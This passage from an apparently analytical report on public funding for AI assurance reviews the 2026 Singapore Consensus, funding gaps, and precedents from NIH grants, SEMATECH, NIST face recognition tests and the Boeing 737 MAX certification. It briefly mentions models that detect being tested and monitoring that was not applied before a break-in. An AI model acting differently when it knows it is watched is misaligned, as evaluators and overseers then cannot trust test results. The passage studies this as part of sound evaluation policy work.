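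Researchers and officials from 13 countries took a broader view in May 2026, when they met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people contributed to the result, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, who gave their personal views. In Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the contributors call for faster growth in public and private investment and describe AI auditing as developing but "still immature". Their priorities for evaluation include:

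- benchmarks that still distinguish between the most advanced models, and that measure safety in many languages;
- methods that bring test results closer to performance in real use;
- tests that work even when a model knows it is being tested;
- better documentation, including the tools and settings that a system had during a test;
- secure facilities where outside assessors can examine models.

The consensus may help funders agree on what to fund, but it does not commit anyone to spend money. It identifies research that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. It covers general-purpose AI but not systems built for one task, such as self-driving cars, so a funder that followed it closely would miss many of the systems for which safety engineers most need new methods.

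### Which gaps the money would reach

Most of the organised research addresses the field's gaps in measurement and prediction, with much less on the gaps in engineering practice and the supply of assessors.

| Gap | Schemes that address it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | AI Forge's evaluation challenges; CAISI's research and guidance | Everyday civilian uses, and how severe a harm is |
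| Prediction | AI Forge's work on predictive evaluation and on assurance over time; NSF's test beds | Companies' records of real use; follow-up for longer than a year |
| Engineering practice | Guidance on risk tolerance under H.R. 8516; MITRE's proposed laboratories | Money for shared reference data and for trials of complete methods |
| Assessors | The British professional consortium; the proposed auditing clearinghouse | Money to train people and to check whether their verdicts are right |

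The pattern partly reflects who can apply, since AI Forge pays universities, and academics build their careers more on new methods than on collecting routine data or checking whether two assessors agree. It also reflects the programme's purpose, because defence agencies need to know whether an AI system will withstand an attack and have no special reason to pay for medical data such as 6,000 readings of patients' blood pressure.

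Some of the neglected work would be cheap. If a nurse's time costs $60 an hour, the 1,000 hours of comparison readings for the hospital robot would cost $60,000. One AI Forge project at the first-cycle cap would pay for 25 such data sets. Kim and colleagues' method for outside assessors needs a trial in which two assessors independently grade the same systems. If each assessment cost $20,000, a trial of 30 systems would cost $1.2 million, also below the cap. The trial would show how often qualified people disagree, which a clearinghouse would need to know before it could use repeat audits to catch dishonest ones. But such a trial doesn't clearly fit any of the nine current AI Forge challenges.

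Other gaps would need more than research grants. A university cannot track how a model behaves in use unless the developer shares its records. Governments could make such access a condition of contracts, or AI Forge could ask companies to contribute anonymised records along with their model credits. Paying for training will not produce many assessors unless graduates can expect steady work, which depends on whether laws such as Illinois's create demand for careful audits.

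Casper and Mindermann also report that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. For example, they consider the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images fairly mature, and say the main obstacles are a lack of common standards and slow adoption. Similarly, OpenAI already had monitoring software but did not apply it to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A larger research budget would not have changed that, but a rule requiring someone to check the monitoring before each test might have.

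## Have earlier public-private investments matured a testing field?

Advocates of funding for AI assurance often cite precedents. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to the Human Genome Project and to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which it says increased biotechnology patenting "without crowding out private investment". Neither set out to develop testing methods. Three other cases are closer to AI assurance: a consortium of chip makers that shared the cost of trying out new equipment, a government laboratory that tests face recognition software, and an aviation regulator that let Boeing employees do some of the certification work on Boeing aircraft.

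### Medical research grants and private patents

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest evidence about the NIH. It studied how NIH grants from 1980 to 2005 affected patenting by drug and biotechnology companies. Simply comparing grants with patents could mislead. For example, the success of the leukaemia drug Gleevec may have led both the NIH and companies to spend more on research into how cells signal to each other. Patents in that area would then rise along with grants, even if the grants had no effect on patenting.

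To get around this, the economists used a quirk in the NIH's funding rules. Panels of scientists rank the applications in their own field. Each NIH institute, which usually covers a disease or a part of the body, then combines the panels' rankings and funds applications in order until its budget runs out. An application that comes fifth against strong competition in its panel gets about the same priority as one that comes fifth against weak competition in another, so luck plays a large part in which applications near the cut-off get funded.

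Suppose the ten cancer applications closest to the cut-off are for $2 million each, and five are about cell signalling and five about tumours. If chance alone decided which succeeded, each area would get $5 million on average. If two of the signalling applications and three of the tumour applications succeed, signalling gets $1 million less than that and tumour research gets $1 million more. Azoulay and colleagues calculated these differences, or windfalls, for 14,085 combinations of disease, science and year, using the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. If windfalls reflected growing excitement about a field, those from the year before or after would probably have predicted an area's funding, but they did not.

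An extra $10 million for a research area led to an estimated 2.7 more private patents, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, of about zero to 5.3. A comparison that did not rely on windfalls gave 3.6 patents with a narrower margin of error, but it is more vulnerable to the Gleevec problem. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, gave 3.1. The effect is probably positive, but its size is uncertain.

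To test for displacement, Azoulay and colleagues counted all private patents in related areas, including those that did not cite NIH research. If public money had merely replaced private research, this total would not have changed. It rose, which is evidence against complete displacement. But they measured patents, not companies' spending, and they point out that patents could increase even if companies spent less, for instance because companies hired NIH-trained scientists. The claim that the NIH did not crowd out private investment therefore goes a little beyond the evidence. The study also concerns grants for scientific research. Economists studying subsidies paid directly to companies have found full displacement in some cases and very little in others.

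The result is encouraging for university programmes such as AI Forge, but it describes the effect of somewhat more money in established fields, where the average area, weighted by size, received about $41 million a year. Starting a new field may be harder. Drug companies could also patent what they built on the research, an incentive that open test methods don't offer. The benefits also came slowly, as only about 20% of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research that a patent cited within ten years. AI assurance needs methods that apply to current models sooner than that.

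### A consortium of chip makers

In 1987, 14 US chip makers formed a research consortium called SEMATECH while Japanese companies were taking over much of their market. The US defence department paid almost half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how the consortium worked. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and members lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff. SEMATECH bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it and told its members what it had learned, so they did not each have to try out the same machine. AI developers could share the work of checking evaluation and monitoring tools in a similar way.

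Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons for joining. Members might commit to research they would otherwise leave to their rivals, which would raise their total spending, or they might share research each would have done anyway, which would lower it. In the earlier example of six AI developers and a test method that costs 60, nobody builds the method alone, so a consortium raises spending from zero to 60. But if the method were worth 70 to each developer, all six would build their own, for a total of 360. A consortium would then cut spending by 300 without making anyone less safe.

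To find out which effect was larger, Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at 71 companies, including six SEMATECH members, from 1970 to 1993. They estimated that membership reduced a company's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales relative to non-members, or $300 million a year in total. They concluded that sharing was the better explanation. They argued that sharing does not justify a subsidy, because companies that save money by working together already have an incentive to do so.

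Their estimate has not held up well. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, ran the original data through a later version of the same software and could not reproduce many of the results. One published figure was about a hundred times too large, and 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added more companies and five more years of data, but their estimates varied widely with the companies and years they included. They thought members had probably cut their research spending somewhat, but did not trust the model enough to say much more.

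They also disagreed about what a cut would mean. Sharing can increase research. Suppose two companies must each spend 10 on the same groundwork before they can spend 5 on a product that would earn 12. Neither goes ahead, because it would pay 15 to earn 12. If they split the groundwork, each pays 10 in total and both products become worthwhile. A fall in members' spending therefore does not show whether a subsidy was justified. Likewise, if AI companies spent less on assurance after joining a public programme, they might be cutting duplicate work or letting taxpayers pay for work they would have done anyway. The programme would need to track which methods the companies developed and used, as well as how much they spent.

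Better evidence of SEMATECH's value came in 1996, when the subsidy ended and its members kept funding it, paying more than they had before. They evidently thought it was worth the money, though this does not show that the earlier subsidy had been necessary. However, three members had left by early 1993, complaining that SEMATECH now gave cash to equipment makers instead of developing ways to make more advanced chips. Smaller companies said they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers. The US chip industry did recover during these years, but Irwin and Klenow note that the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips to microprocessors.

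SEMATECH's members could tell whether a new machine produced more working chips, and they kept the profit if it did. AI developers would gain in a similar way from a shared monitor that stops costly break-ins, but not from a test that delays their products. SEMATECH's members also paid a fixed share of their sales, while the AI companies in AI Forge contribute computing power and model credits. At SEMATECH's 1% rate, without its cap, Anthropic would owe about $670 million a year, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

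### Face recognition tests

Face recognition is a learned technology that the US government has tested for more than two decades. Anyone in the world can enter NIST's tests for free. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which hides how the software works, and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps secret. NIST then publishes the program's accuracy next to the developer's name. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025), the tests now run continuously, but a developer can submit to the main tracks only once every four months. This limit makes it harder to tune a program to the test by trial and error.

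In 2018, NIST exactly repeated a 2013 test in which programs searched for a person among police photographs of 1.6 million people. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports how often the best program missed somebody who was in the database.

| What counts as a miss | Best program in 2013 | Best program in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person is not among the top 20 matches | 2.9% | 0.15% |
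| The right person is not the top match | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| The right person's score is below a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The strict threshold allows a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database. The first row is relevant to a detective who can look through 20 faces, and the last row to a licensing office that checks tens of thousands of applicants a day and can review only a few possible matches by hand. The difference between the two rows grows with the size of the database. In a database of 12 million people, with one photograph of each, a Microsoft program failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. At the strict threshold, the lowest miss rate was 10.7%. Even for a task this well defined, a program's accuracy depends on how people will use it.

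Grother and colleagues write that NIST's tests have fostered improvements, but they attribute the large gains after 2013 to the replacement of older methods with deep neural networks. NIST was already testing face recognition between 2010 and 2013, when the best developer reduced its misses by only about 30%. From 2013 to 2018, the lowest rate of misses at the top rank fell by 94%. Testing probably did not cause most of the later improvement, since NIST ran tests in both periods. Nobody can say how much the tests contributed, because no comparable industry went without them.

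The benefit to buyers is clearer. In this market, they can tell careful work from poor work without having to trust the seller. Error rates in the same scenario ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%, and Grother and colleagues advised against deploying some developers' programs. A police force could not have learned this from sales brochures. Vendors care about the results too. In August 2026, the identity technology company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) issued a press release about its performance in the latest test. Weaker results are also public. An Entrust program came 178th in one category in January 2026, up from 289th for the previous version, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

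NIST could do this because its records show, apart from clerical errors, whether two photographs are of the same person. Every program also did the same task, and NIST had enough photographs to measure even small error rates. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for the safety of a general-purpose model, because people disagree about what counts as harmful and the model can do so many different things. Such a model may also detect that it is being tested, which a face recognition program cannot do.

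The way developers submit programs would also be harder to copy, because AI companies may not want to send the weights of their best models to an outside laboratory. Secure enclaves could solve this problem, but they would not supply the missing answer key.

The face tests also had limits that would matter for AI assurance. The 2018 report did not cover how well people reviewed the matches, how automated border gates performed with live travellers, or how accuracy varied between demographic groups, which NIST planned to report separately. The tested programs were prototypes, so a customer might have an older version. NIST had greatly matured the measurement of one component, but a police force still had to find out how its officers would use the results.

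### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. MCAS was conventional software, so the failure occurred in a field with mature methods and a long safety record.

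Good Morning America reported that Congress requires the FAA to have a programme that delegates some certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees therefore did some of this work for the FAA. Delegation is useful because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the regulator cannot check every part itself. But it works only if the regulator understands the most important decisions and can overrule the manufacturer.

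*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that FAA guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing aircraft model, and that engineers in the office overseeing Boeing struggled to balance certification work with supervision. Air Freight News' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms* adds that the agency had limited engineering resources.

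The inquiries also found problems with independence. In March 2020, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) reported that the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had inherent conflicts of interest. It also found that Boeing had concealed crucial information and that FAA managers had rejected their own experts' safety concerns. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator serves the company it is supposed to oversee. Democratic staff wrote that report, but a Senate Commerce Committee inquiry under a Republican chairman raised similar concerns. The committee's staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

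Yet the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. An auditor who checked only for compliance could therefore have approved the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed. The compliance audits that Illinois will require of AI developers could miss safety problems in the same way.

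Oversight has been slow to improve. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's processes were not effective. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), one reason was that the FAA did not use data to decide what to audit. The 2024 audit covered manufacturing, not design, but it showed that the FAA still had trouble supervising Boeing after two disasters and years of political attention.

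Aviation regulators relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades while flying became very safe, so delegation can work. But the 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator lacks both the knowledge to question a company's safety argument and the will to act on its own experts' doubts. AI regulators will depend on developers even more if they cannot hire people who understand the models.

### Conditions for success

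The four cases suggest six conditions for a successful programme.

| Condition | Evidence from the cases | Does AI assurance meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| People can check results against a known answer | NIST knew who was in each photograph; chip makers could count working chips | For narrow claims, such as whether a model can reach the internet, but not for general safety |
| Companies gain from using the results | SEMATECH's members kept paying; drug companies took out patents | Partly: monitoring can prevent expensive incidents, but a strict test can delay a product |
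| The assessor controls the test | NIST kept its photographs secret; Boeing employees helped to certify Boeing's aircraft | Partly: NIST has begun secret tests of AI models, but most developers still choose their own assessors |
| The assessor understands the system | The FAA did not fully understand the assessments of MCAS | Rarely: qualified people are scarce and often lack access |
| Funding lasts long enough | NIH grants took years to lead to patents; NIST has run its tests for two decades | Not yet: AI Forge projects last 12 months |
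| Somebody acts on bad results | Buyers can avoid a poor face recognition program; FAA managers rejected their experts' concerns | Partly: developers have paused training after incidents, but they usually make that decision themselves |

How much each condition matters depends on the programme. SEMATECH's members ran their own tests, which was reasonable because they would use the equipment themselves. Independence matters much more when an assessor tells passengers or patients that somebody else's product is safe. Similarly, an official who has to approve or reject a product needs some way to find out whether the test was right, while a researcher can explore an idea without a known answer.

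A government can help directly with some of these conditions by paying for longer projects, hiring engineers and keeping test data secret. It cannot simply buy a set of correct answers for testing general safety, but NIST's experience suggests starting with tasks where the right answer is already known or will be known within months. A triage tool is one example, because doctors can follow up its patients.

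Four hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. All four cases are American, and they had different aims, so a programme to fund biology may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to why an aircraft regulator failed. Advocates also tend to cite programmes remembered as successes, and critics can find failures to cite. A fairer test would start with a complete list of public-private research and testing programmes, including those that ended with little notice, and record which conditions each one met before looking at how it turned out.

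The evidence for independence is stronger than for the other five conditions, because the trial in Gujarat randomly assigned polluting factories to different audit rules. The evidence for the others comes mostly from histories in which many things changed at once.
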